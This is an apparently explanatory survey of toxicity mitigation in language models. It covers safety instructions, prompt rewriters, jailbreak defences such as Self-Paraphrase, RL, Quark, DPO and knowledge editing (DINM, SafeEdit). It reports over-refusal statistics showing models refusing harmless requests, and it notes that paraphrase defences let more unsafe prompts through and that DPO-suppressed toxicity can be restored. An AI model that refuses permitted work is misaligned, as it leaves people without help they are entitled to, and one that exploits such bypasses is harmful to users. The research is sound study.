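A permanent instruction affects every user and risks making the model refuse harmless requests. Meta released the Llama 2 chat model in July 2023 with a default system prompt that told it to avoid harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. The following month, after complaints about such refusals, Meta recommended removing the prompt as the default. It cited overly broad instructions to be cautious as one cause of the refusals.

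### What a safety instruction costs

An instruction can also make ordinary answers worse, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Right Token, Right Time* while testing new steering methods on two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find a strong safety instruction for comparison, they tried wordings from a single sentence to a list of rules and kept the one whose output was least toxic while still coherent. This instruction prohibits slurs, profanity and threats, tells the model to turn offensive openings in a constructive direction, and requires text suitable for children.

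On toxic prompts, the paper's two steering methods reduced toxicity more than this instruction did, except when they steered only a small share of the tokens. One prompt was a complaint, full of swearing, about the decline of a gaming community. Even with all the rules in the prompt, the model's continuation described the community as a "shit show".

To test whether the intervention made answers less helpful, Eshraghi and colleagues gave the models 200 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each answer with the same model's answer without the intervention. These judges had to ignore tone and safety unless they made an answer less helpful or harder to understand. A win rate below 50 per cent means the judges more often preferred the answer without the intervention.

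| Model and intervention | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | | | 23.0 |
| Gemma, safety instruction | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 |
| Gemma, steering at every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Llama, none | | | 21.4 |
| Llama, safety instruction | 44.3% | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Llama, steering at every token | 43.1% | 45.6% | 36.9 |

The instruction lowered the win rate about as much as steering at every token did, but it hardly changed perplexity. A developer who checked only perplexity would have concluded that the instruction had no downside. The size of the drop in win rate is uncertain, because Claude Sonnet's win rates for the instruction are only slightly more than one standard deviation below 50.

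The loss seems to come from the instruction's content, not just the extra text. In the same experiments, an instruction to express fear or sadness left the win rates between 48 and 50 per cent. In one printed example, a model with the safety instruction was asked how US states got their names. It replied, "I'm not sure why you think the name of a state is important." The reply is evasive and slightly hostile, but it contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass it.

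Eshraghi and colleagues tested a limited set of wordings on two base models, which have no training in following rules. These tests are too limited to support their claim that any method that beats their instruction improves on what prompt engineering alone can achieve. An instruction-tuned model might obey the same rules better, and it might also refuse more often.

Strict rules can also change the tone or content of answers that need offensive language. A novelist who asks for a believable quarrel may get one that is too polite. The moderator's question reaches the model unchanged, but a rule against using slurs may stop the model from quoting the words that make a comment dehumanising. Unlike a list of banned words, an instruction can make an exception for quotation and fiction. The model then has to judge when the exception applies, and a user can falsely claim that a request qualifies.

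## Offensive wording and harmful requests

Rewriters and rules against slurs act on words, but many requests that a model should decline contain no offensive words. The label "toxic prompt" covers three different things. Offensive wording is rude, insulting or obscene language. A hateful stance is contempt for a person or group, which people can also express politely. A harmful request asks for help in hurting someone, whatever its tone. The invented prompts below combine these in different ways.

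| Prompt | Offensive wording | Hateful stance | Harmful request | What a rewriter should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why won't this bloody printer connect, you useless lump of code? | yes | no | no | Drop the insult, or change nothing if the model answers well anyway |
| Wasn't our street so much nicer before the foreigners came? | no | yes | no | Change nothing, and leave it to the model to reply without agreeing |
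| Could you kindly help me write a letter that will frighten my neighbour into moving out? | no | no | yes | Change nothing, so that the model or a guard can refuse |
| Help me scare the stupid cow next door into moving out. | yes | yes | yes | Send the original to a safety check before changing any words |

A rewriter guided by a toxicity score would probably edit the prompts about the printer and the "stupid cow" and leave the other two unchanged. Editing the printer prompt does little harm. Editing the "stupid cow" prompt would produce something like "Help me scare the woman next door into moving out", which asks for the same help but hides the user's contempt. A guard that read only the edited prompt would have less evidence, so it should read the original.

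Softening the question about the street carries a different risk. Suppose the rewriter turns it into "Wasn't our street nicer in the past?" and the model replies, "Yes, it sounds as if it was." That answer is harmless as a reply to the rewritten question, but the user sees it below the original message and will read it as agreement with what they said about foreigners.

### When the model paraphrases the request first

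Models also refuse some harmless requests because they are worded like harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues tested this in *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 harmless prompts worded like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, one harmless prompt is about killing a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts with its original system prompt and 14 per cent without it. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces them to safety training, in which a model can learn to refuse prompts containing harmless phrases that happened to appear in harmful examples.

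*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used XSTest to compare 11 defences on six small open models from 2024. The defences act on the model's input or output to try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. One of them, Self-Paraphrase, is close to a prompt rewriter, since the model rewords the request and then responds to its own version. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The table shows how many unsafe prompts the models failed to reject and how many harmless ones they fully refused.

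| Model | Unsafe accepted, no defence | Unsafe accepted, paraphrase | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 31.5% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 24.1% | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 19.1% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 31.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 30.2% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

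Paraphrasing made five of the six models accept more unsafe prompts. On Llama, the number rose from 15 to 63 out of 200. (The paper gives the number of unsafe prompts as 250, but XSTest has 200, and Llama's initial rate of 7.5 per cent would not be a whole number of prompts out of 250.) The increase on Mistral was only about six prompts and could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low, but they fell on only three models.

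Zhang and colleagues explain that a paraphrase often preserves the harmful intent. This explains why paraphrasing would fail to help as a defence, but not why it makes Llama accept four times as many unsafe prompts. The paraphrase probably also uses milder words, which removes cues that the model relies on to refuse. This is an inference, but it fits the finding in *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) that refusal in eight open models depends partly on individual words, in both harmless and harmful requests. If it is right, detoxifying rewriters could also make models accept more unsafe prompts, since they are built to produce mild wording.

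The paraphrase may also have changed some requests so much that the model gave a harmless answer to a different question, which would still count as accepting the unsafe prompt. One printed example suggests this can happen. When asked XSTest's nonsense question of why black beans should never be president, a model using Self-Paraphrase responded with remarks on equality and the right to vote. Checking whether the accepted answers contained harmful help would show how often this happened.

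XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain questions, so these results don't show how well paraphrasing works against jailbreaks. The results also come from small models. Zhang and colleagues used a more capable commercial model only to classify answers, and they acknowledge that such models may behave differently.

### What the defences cost

The table below compares Self-Paraphrase with four other defences that act on the input, all tested on Llama 3.1 8B. The maths column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The next column shows how well the model followed instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. Token counts are averages per request on Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary user questions.

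| Defence | Unsafe accepted | Harmless refused | Maths | Instructions | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 4.8% | 81% | 75% | 67 | 504 |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31.5% | 2.8% | 64% | 18% | 183 | 568 |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety instruction) | 3.0% | 11.7% | 48% | 76% | 108 | 455 |
| Intention Analysis (identifies the user's aim first) | 2.0% | 14.0% | 62% | 43% | 579 | 634 |
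| Self-Defend (has the model check the request first) | 1.5% | 17.2% | 81% | 67% | 214 | 532 |
| PPL (rejects prompts with high perplexity) | 7.0% | 18.0% | 81% | 74% | 77 | 544 |

Paraphrasing adds few tokens but makes models much worse at following instructions, probably because the model drops details such as a word limit when it rewords the request. Accuracy fell from just over 50 per cent to 19 per cent for Mistral and Qwen2, the only other models with accuracy results. A rewriter that changes only offensive words should reduce accuracy less.

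The defences that made Llama accept fewer unsafe prompts also made it refuse more harmless ones. Results on one model do not reliably predict results on another. With Self-Defend, Llama's maths score did not change, but Mistral's fell from 55 to 1 per cent, and Mistral refused 81 per cent of the harmless prompts. With PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety first, DeepSeek accepted 7.5 per cent of unsafe prompts, down from 18.1 per cent, but Llama's acceptance rate rose to 25.6 per cent. PriorityGoal also reduced Llama's maths score to 8 per cent and increased the number of tokens read to 811.

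Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based filters such as PPL for general-purpose assistants because these filters preserve accuracy and add little overhead. Their own figures make this advice hard to accept. With PPL, each of the six models fully refused between 43 and 45 per cent of the Open Assistant questions, compared with less than 3 per cent without a defence, while Llama accepted only one fewer unsafe prompt in 200.

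These figures exclude partial refusals, which the paper reports separately. The counts seem inconsistent, because full and partial refusals of harmless prompts add up to 106 per cent for Self-Defend on Qwen2.

### Polite replies to hateful messages

The reply to the question about the street should not agree, but a toxicity score cannot measure agreement because Perspective scores the reply alone, as h(y). Whether "Yes, I think so too" is offensive depends on the message it answers, so a measure of stance must use both texts, as s(x, y).

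In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied agreement in 2,000 Reddit threads, adding replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3. Annotators judged that 42 per cent of human replies to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13 per cent of replies to inoffensive ones. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. The researchers suspect that Reddit users who disagree with an offensive comment often do not reply, in which case models trained on such threads learn mostly from those who agree.

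DialoGPT's developers removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3 per cent of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66 per cent of Reddit users' offensive replies. This filtering apparently removed most of the swearing, but the model could still insult people or agree with insults.

Detoxification can increase agreement with offensive messages, as Jing Qian and Xifeng Yan found in their 2022 paper *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*. They treated a reply's stance as unacceptable only if it supported an offensive message. On DialoGPT, they compared their context-dependent prefix with an ordinary one trained on replies that were neither offensive nor supportive of an offensive message. They used Perspective to score toxicity and a separate classifier to score how strongly the replies supported offensive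 messages.

| DialoGPT with | Toxicity of replies | Support for offensive messages |
|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.156 | 0.253 |
| ordinary prefix | 0.158 | 0.323 |
| context-dependent prefix | 0.157 | 0.225 |

The ordinary prefix raised the model's support for offensive messages by more than a quarter, even though the three versions had similar toxicity scores. In one example, which contains no rude words, a user wrote "i'll kill them again" and the model with the ordinary prefix replied "Sounds like fun". The ordinary prefix also made the model disagree with offensive messages more often (0.314, up from 0.261), so it seems to have made replies less neutral overall.

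The context-dependent prefix lowered support only slightly, and Qian and Yan say it cannot guarantee a safe stance. They also tried controlling the stance only when a classifier flagged the user's message as offensive. Support was still 0.315, partly because the classifier was right only 79 per cent of the time. These experiments used small chatbots without modern safety training, so the rates are weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

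### Rewriting compared with refusal

A user who is needlessly refused knows they have no answer and can ask again, but if a bad rewrite changes the question, the user may never notice that the answer is to a different one. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the user the rewritten prompt.

Refusing is better than rewriting the prompt when the request itself is harmful. If a user wants a letter that would harm a neighbour, for example, milder wording does not protect the neighbour. When only the wording is offensive, the model should answer the question, with or without a rewrite, because refusing would withhold help over the user's tone. If the user expresses a hateful opinion, the model can often simply reply and disagree. Baheti and colleagues think this may be better than ending the output whenever a classifier flags the user's message, which was common practice at the time,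 and they point out that such classifiers often raise false alarms.

A content moderator judging a comment needs the model to read the original, but may then want a civil version to suggest to the commenter. Asking for that version is harmless even when the comment is hateful, yet models often refuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify offensive English texts while keeping their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3 to 32 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include answers that added moral advice, so outright refusals were rarer.

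Only about a fifth of the refused texts in HateXplain, the dataset that drew the most refusals, contained swear words, so swearing was not the main cause. The dataset names many social groups. Relative to their share of the datasets, texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals, and texts about religion 1.49 times. A moderator would therefore get less help with these kinds of abuse. Other models misunderstand the task. In an example from *DetoxLLM* (2024), a chat model asked to rewrite an insulting message instead apologised to the message's author and asked for more respectful language.

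*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) argues for mediation on the grounds that removing posts or users rarely settles the underlying dispute. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had twelve models assess the arguments in Reddit quarrels and write calming messages. For the six open models, they also used a small language model to simulate how the users would continue the conversation. The simulated users wrote fewer hostile words and exclamation marks, but argued almost as much as before. Real users may react differently.

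When a model mediates a quarrel, removing offensive wording from the thread first would also remove evidence of who insulted whom, which is needed to judge fairly. If the model refused to read the thread, it could not mediate at all. Rewriting is more useful when one party asks for a civil version of an angry message before sending it, because that person can check whether the new version still makes the complaint.

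## Training the model by reinforcement learning

Rewriters, vector searches and safety instructions don't change the model's weights, so they have to be applied to every request, whereas training changes the weights once. With DAPT, the model learns to imitate clean documents but gets no feedback on the abusive sentences it writes itself. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback. The model writes continuations, a classifier scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

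### From a toxicity score to a reward

A toxicity score h(y) runs from 0 to 1, so r(x, y) = 1 − h(y) can serve as the reward for a continuation y of a prompt x. Perspective returns only this number, with no hint about which token to change. Reinforcement learning therefore works by trial, comparing many sampled continuations and shifting probability towards the better ones. In its usual form, it looks for the weights θ that maximise

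J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( p_θ(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x) ) ]

The first term is the average reward of continuations drawn from the model in training, p_θ. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, p₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL( p_θ ‖ p₀ ) = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) · log( p_θ(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

which is zero when both models give every text the same probability. It grows when the new model favours texts that were unlikely under the original. The constant β sets the price of this drift.

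Training needs the penalty because the reward ignores fluency, relevance and variety. Without it, the best possible model would answer every prompt with whichever sentence the classifier scores as cleanest. With it, the ideal model has a simple form:

p*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The invented example below applies this formula to a prompt with three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Reward | Original probability | β = 2 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |
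|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.1 | 60% | 51% | 4% | 0% |
| A civil sentence on the subject | 0.8 | 39% | 47% | 90% | 0.2% |
| "Have a lovely day!" | 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 6% | 99.8% |

If β is too high, most of the insults remain. If it is too low, the model wishes everybody a lovely day.

The penalty also limits the damage from some classifier errors, because gibberish that the classifier scores as non-toxic is usually improbable under the original model. It gives little protection against errors on ordinary text, so training will suppress harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly marks as toxic.

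### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced direct optimisation of the reward with ordinary next-token training on sorted samples. They used GPT-2 Large and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt.
2. Perspective scores the continuations, which go into a pool.
3. The software sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five equal bins. Each bin has its own reward token, a new vocabulary item, from r₁ for the most toxic bin to r₅ for the least toxic.
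4. The model trains to predict each continuation from its prompt and the token of its bin.
5. The model writes new continuations with r₅ in front of each prompt. These join the pool, and the method returns to step 3.
6. After training, the software puts r₅ in front of every prompt.

Because the bins are relative, the standard rises as the pool improves. The training objective in step 4 is to maximise

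E[ log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β · Σ_t KL( p₀(·|y_<t, x) ‖ p_θ(·|y_<t, x, r_k) ) ]

The first term raises the probability of bin k's texts after that bin's token. The second compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position t. The models appear in the opposite order from the earlier formula, so this version mainly penalises the new model for giving low probability to tokens that were likely under the original, which should help preserve variety.

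Lu and colleagues found that training on the toxic bins as well as the best one keeps the text varied. When they trained only on the best bin, expected maximum toxicity on their validation prompts fell further, from 0.194 to 0.115. However, perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Removing the KL penalty had much less effect, with toxicity at 0.192 and perplexity at 13.3. Quark seems to stay close to the original model mostly by imitating a varied pool of the model's own text, rather than through the KL penalty.

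Lu and colleagues report that on 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.196 and toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035. Expected maximum toxicity also fell on story prompts from another dataset, from 0.572 to 0.193.

Perspective supplied both the reward and these results, so the human evaluation matters more than usual. On the RealToxicityPrompts test, raters found Quark's continuation less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 per cent. Quark and DAPT tied, each being rated less toxic in 12 per cent of comparisons, although DAPT's expected maximum toxicity was more than twice Quark's by Perspective's scores. The tie contradicts the paper's claim that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline on both sets of prompts. The test may have been too easy to separate the methods, since most single continuations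 of harmless prompts are non-toxic.

### PPO and DPO

Lu and colleagues also tested PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method. In PPO, each continuation earns its reward minus a drift penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log( p_θ(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

A second network estimates the current model's expected reward. If a continuation earns more than this estimate, PPO makes its tokens more probable, and otherwise less probable. PPO also limits the size of each update, because a large step based on a few lucky samples could ruin the model. It nearly matched Quark, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.218, but needed more parameters and longer training.

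Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no sampling or scoring during training. Its data consist of prompts with two continuations each, a preferred one (y_w) and a rejected one (y_l). The method follows from the formula for p* above. Rearranging that formula gives the reward as β · log( p*(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ), plus a constant that is the same for every continuation of a prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two continuations, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. DPO minimises

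L = −log σ( β · log[ p_θ(y_w|x) / p₀(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ p_θ(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and L is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the polite continuation twice as probable and the toxic one four times less probable. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, and L falls to 0.59.

The loss would be the same if the polite continuation became half as probable and the toxic one sixteen times less probable, because it depends only on the difference between the two terms. DPO can therefore suppress the toxic continuation without making the polite one more probable. The freed probability then goes to texts outside the pair, which the training data don't cover.

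### A table with mixed baselines

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) compiles a table that appears to rank these methods on GPT-2 Large. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table and adds a new method, LTLA. TRACE and LTLA both work at decoding time, estimating how likely the rest of the text is to be non-toxic after each candidate token and reweighting the probabilities accordingly. The selection below covers non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. Diversity is measured by distinct word pairs, as above.

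| GPT-2 Large with | Origin of the row | Exp. max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | apparently a new run | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DAPT | copied from 2021 | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| PPO | copied from 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | copied from 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| DPO | new run | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
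| TRACE | new run | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | new run | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

The copied rows were measured against a different baseline. In Lu and colleagues' paper, the unmodified model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527, not 0.385, on the same test prompts. The model had not changed, so the likely cause is the drift in Perspective that Pozzobon and colleagues documented. In the combined table, DAPT seems to make GPT-2 more toxic, although it lowered toxicity relative to its original baseline. For the same reason, readers cannot tell from the table whether DPO removes more toxicity than Quark or PPO.

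The perplexity column has a similar fault. PPO and Quark slightly raised perplexity from the baseline of 11.31 in Lu and colleagues' paper, but the column makes them appear to have roughly halved it. Niu and colleagues list the unmodified model with the same toxicity of 0.527 but a perplexity of 25.5, which suggests that Lu and colleagues calculated perplexity differently. If so, Lu and colleagues' comparison of Quark with DExperts is also unfair to DExperts, because they copied its perplexity of 32.41 from the 2021 paper.

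Weng and colleagues interpret the low perplexities of PPO, Quark and DPO as a sign of repetitive or unnatural text. The mixed baselines better explain the figures for PPO and Quark, but not for DPO, which Weng and colleagues ran themselves. DPO's perplexity fell from 25.57 to 21.59, and its diversity also fell.

Lower perplexity can come with less variety because the most predictable continuation is only one of many good ones. Suppose a reference model gives "people" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, and "voters" and "fans" 0.25 each. A model that samples words with these probabilities has a perplexity of about 2.8, while one that always writes "people" has a perplexity of 2 but no variety.

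Weng and colleagues also measured entropy, which shows on a logarithmic scale how many different continuations a model spreads its probability over. DPO lowered it from 52.1 to 39.5, while TRACE left it nearly unchanged at 52.5. DPO therefore reduced the effective number of continuations per prompt about 6,000-fold if entropy was measured in bits, and by more if it was measured with natural logarithms.

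Individual texts can still read well despite this loss of variety. On Gemma-2B, a newer model, DPO cut expected maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.222 and diversity from 0.86 to 0.74, but GPT-4o mini rated the DPO model's text as more fluent than the unmodified model's, at 3.94 against 3.76 out of 5. The narrower range would matter to a writer who asks for ten different openings to a story, though it may hardly matter to someone who wants one answer.

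### What DPO changes inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Each layer of such a model has thousands of neurons that respond to patterns in the internal vectors. When a neuron responds, it adds its own fixed vector, which makes some words more probable. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors promote swearwords and insults.

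DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. It instead made many small changes elsewhere, which shifted the model's internal state so that the toxic neurons responded less. The model kept the ability to write abuse but bypassed it. Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by making a few of these neurons respond more easily.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues disputed part of this account in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024). If quieter toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, switching those neurons off in the original model should reduce toxicity as much as DPO did, but it did not. They attributed less than a third of the reduction to the toxic neurons and the rest to small changes across many other neurons, some of which push the text away from toxicity. Some of the changes, though, made toxic text more likely.

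The two accounts differ on where the reduction comes from, but neither shows that DPO erases what the model learned about abusive language. A low toxicity score after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour will not return, especially if other people can modify the weights.

DPO can reduce toxicity even in languages that are absent from the training pairs. *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained multilingual models on English pairs only. For one of them, mGPT, the toxicity probability averaged over 17 languages fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent. The effect was stronger for languages whose sentences the model represents similarly to their English translations. A developer would still have to test each language, since the average can hide weak results and toxicity classifiers are less reliable in some languages.

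### Training on text the model has rewritten

DPO needs pairs of toxic and polite text, and a model can write both halves itself. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, use this idea to combine rewriting with training. The model rewrites its own toxic output, and the user's prompt stays as it is. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes text and then marks the toxic expressions in it. The most frequent ones, usually 50, form a "signal list". For Llama 3.1 8B, the list includes "lazy", "stupid" and "threat".
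2. The model continues prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset that contains mostly implicit hate. Whenever a word from the list appears, the software stops the generation and has the model judge whether the text is toxic.
3. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text, and generation resumes from the new version.
4. DPO then trains the model with the rewritten text as y_w and the original as y_l.

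The table shows results for four instruction-tuned models on 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts. The toxic share is the percentage of outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic share before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 1.85 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 21.5% | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.38 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 13.7% | 2.11 | 4.82 |

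Perplexity rose on three models and more than doubled on two of them. Zhang and colleagues consider the quality high because the values stay below 5. The unmodified models' perplexity was so low that their text may have been repetitive, in which case a rise could be an improvement. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed level or rose by up to about 4 points.

Training on the existing ParaDetox or DetoxLLM pairs removed less toxicity from all four models than training on Zhang and colleagues' self-generated pairs. They present this as evidence for self-generated data, but their pairs came from the same dataset as the test prompts, while the other pairs did not. The comparison with pairs built by CMD's approach from the same 6,000 prompts is fairer, and their method still did better, though by a smaller margin. The toxic share for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 26.8 to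 11.4 per cent with their pairs and to 14.4 per cent with CMD's.

The improvement transferred poorly to other prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested the ToxiGen-trained Llama 3.2 3B on ParaDetox, the share of its outputs that were toxic fell from 9.2 to 7.3 per cent, a reduction of a fifth, compared with three quarters on ToxiGen.

The method also depends on the model's ability to recognise toxic text. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.2 3B separated toxic from harmless text well, with an AUC of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On human-written tweets containing implicit hate, its AUC was only 0.69. If the model misses an abusive sentence, it produces no pair from it, so training cannot directly correct that kind of abuse.

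Rewriting can distort meaning here too. One example in the rewriting instructions turns "That idea is dumb and won't work" into "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective." This removes the judgment that the idea will fail along with the insult. The instructions also ask for text that focuses on growth instead of criticism. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to avoid negative judgments in general, and this would not show up in toxicity scores or MMLU results.

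*Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2024) creates its pairs in the opposite direction. It starts with harmless sentences and has an uncensored model write a neutral and a very toxic paraphrase of each. Training then brings the perplexities of the harmless versions closer to their average and pushes those of the toxic versions away from it. The trained model can write answers itself or paraphrase another model's output. Paraphrasing requires no access to the other model's weights, so a developer could use the trained model to rewrite the output of a commercial chatbot.

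Yu and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can also improve the prompt rewriter. This leaves the main model unchanged, but the rewriter may still alter the user's question.

### Training compared with changing the prompt

The methods differ in the access they require and in when the developer pays for them.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per model | Cost per request | How to undo it |
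|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Text only | None, or training a separate rewriter | Generating the rewrite | Switch off the rewriter |
| Safety instruction | Text only | Writing and testing the text | Reading a few more tokens | Delete the text |
| TIDE | Vector input and a scorer | Choosing the settings | About 29 trial continuations on GPT-2 Large | Switch off the search |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | Weights, plus a scorer or text pairs | Hours or days of computing | Almost none | Restore the old weights |

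Training takes more compute at the start but can take less overall in a service that handles many prompts. Quark took about 100 GPU hours to train. TIDE took 4.42 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large, so it would reach 100 hours after about 81,000 prompts. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed. DPO can take less compute than Quark, but someone has to produce the preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, 20,000 prompts would take about 43 hours.

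The developer has to repeat the training whenever the underlying model changes. The developer can reuse a rewriter or an instruction with the new model, but should test it again. Quark needs a classifier throughout training, so new runs will need a different source of rewards once Perspective closes. DPO can reuse existing preference pairs.

Training has a clear advantage when a harmless prompt leads to toxic text, because the prompt contains almost nothing for a rewriter to remove. The GPT-2 tests of Quark, PPO and DPO used only non-toxic prompts. But changing the weights affects every request, including those that would not have led to toxic text, as the loss of variety under DPO shows. A developer can apply a rewriter or an instruction only when a classifier flags a prompt.

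Training also makes exceptions harder. With prompting, a developer can leave out the safety instruction for a novelist who needs a believable quarrel. With a trained model, the developer would have to keep a second copy or store the change separately. Klein and Nabi's method allows separate storage because it uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices that the developer can remove. With Quark, the developer could instead start the prompt with the reward token r₁, which should produce text like that in the most toxic bin. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the toxic bins before releasing a model, so that users cannot select them.

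## Knowledge editing and the removal of toxic directions

Quark and DPO learn from thousands of samples and can change weights throughout the model. Knowledge editing changes a small set of selected weights, sometimes from a single example, and is meant to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers first developed it to correct facts. ROME (2022), for example, can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by finding the weights that respond to the words "Eiffel Tower" and changing what they contribute to the prediction.

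A toxic prompt often has no such subject to look up. It may run to several sentences, and an answer can be harmful as a whole even if no single word in it is. A good factual edit is also narrow, so changing the Eiffel Tower's location should not change the Louvre's. A detoxifying edit has to generalize from one example to thousands of prompts that share no words with it, without affecting harmless prompts. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out ROME and its successor MEMIT, and introduces a method that locates a layer instead of a subject.

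### How DINM edits a model

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) needs one harmful prompt x, a safe response to it and an unsafe one. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the safe and the unsafe response separately, and DINM records the hidden state h, the model's internal vector, after each layer ℓ.
2. DINM picks the layer where the two differ most, ℓ* = argmax_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖.
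3. In that layer, it unlocks one weight matrix, which produces the output of the layer's MLP (the part that processes each token's vector separately). All other weights stay fixed.
4. It adjusts this matrix in a few training steps to reduce

L = −c · log p_t(y_safe | x, s) + KL( p_t(·|q, s) ‖ p₀(·|q, s) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p_t is the model after t steps, and c is a constant. The logarithm rewards a high probability for the safe response. The KL divergence penalises any change in how the model answers an ordinary question q. The symbol s is a short instruction that DINM adds to the end of every user's request, during the edit and afterwards. It begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer."

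On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the search picked the 29th in 1,147 of 1,350 cases. That layer may have a special role in harmful answers, or the vectors for any two different texts may be furthest apart near the end because internal vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer. Running the search on two safe responses with different wording would show whether it responds to harm at all.

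When Wang and colleagues edited a randomly chosen layer instead of searching for one, the average defence rate fell from 88.6 to 80.3 per cent on LLaMA and from 96.6 to 67.9 per cent on Mistral-7B. The choice of layer therefore matters, but always editing the 29th layer might work as well as searching, and this experiment does not test that.

### SafeEdit and the results

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit to test such edits. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each of nine categories, such as offensive content and physical harm. The researchers combined these 540 questions with 48 jailbreaks, which they call attack prompts, including one that promises the model a tip. GPT-4 also wrote the safe responses, and an older OpenAI model wrote the unsafe ones. The test set has 1,350 cases.

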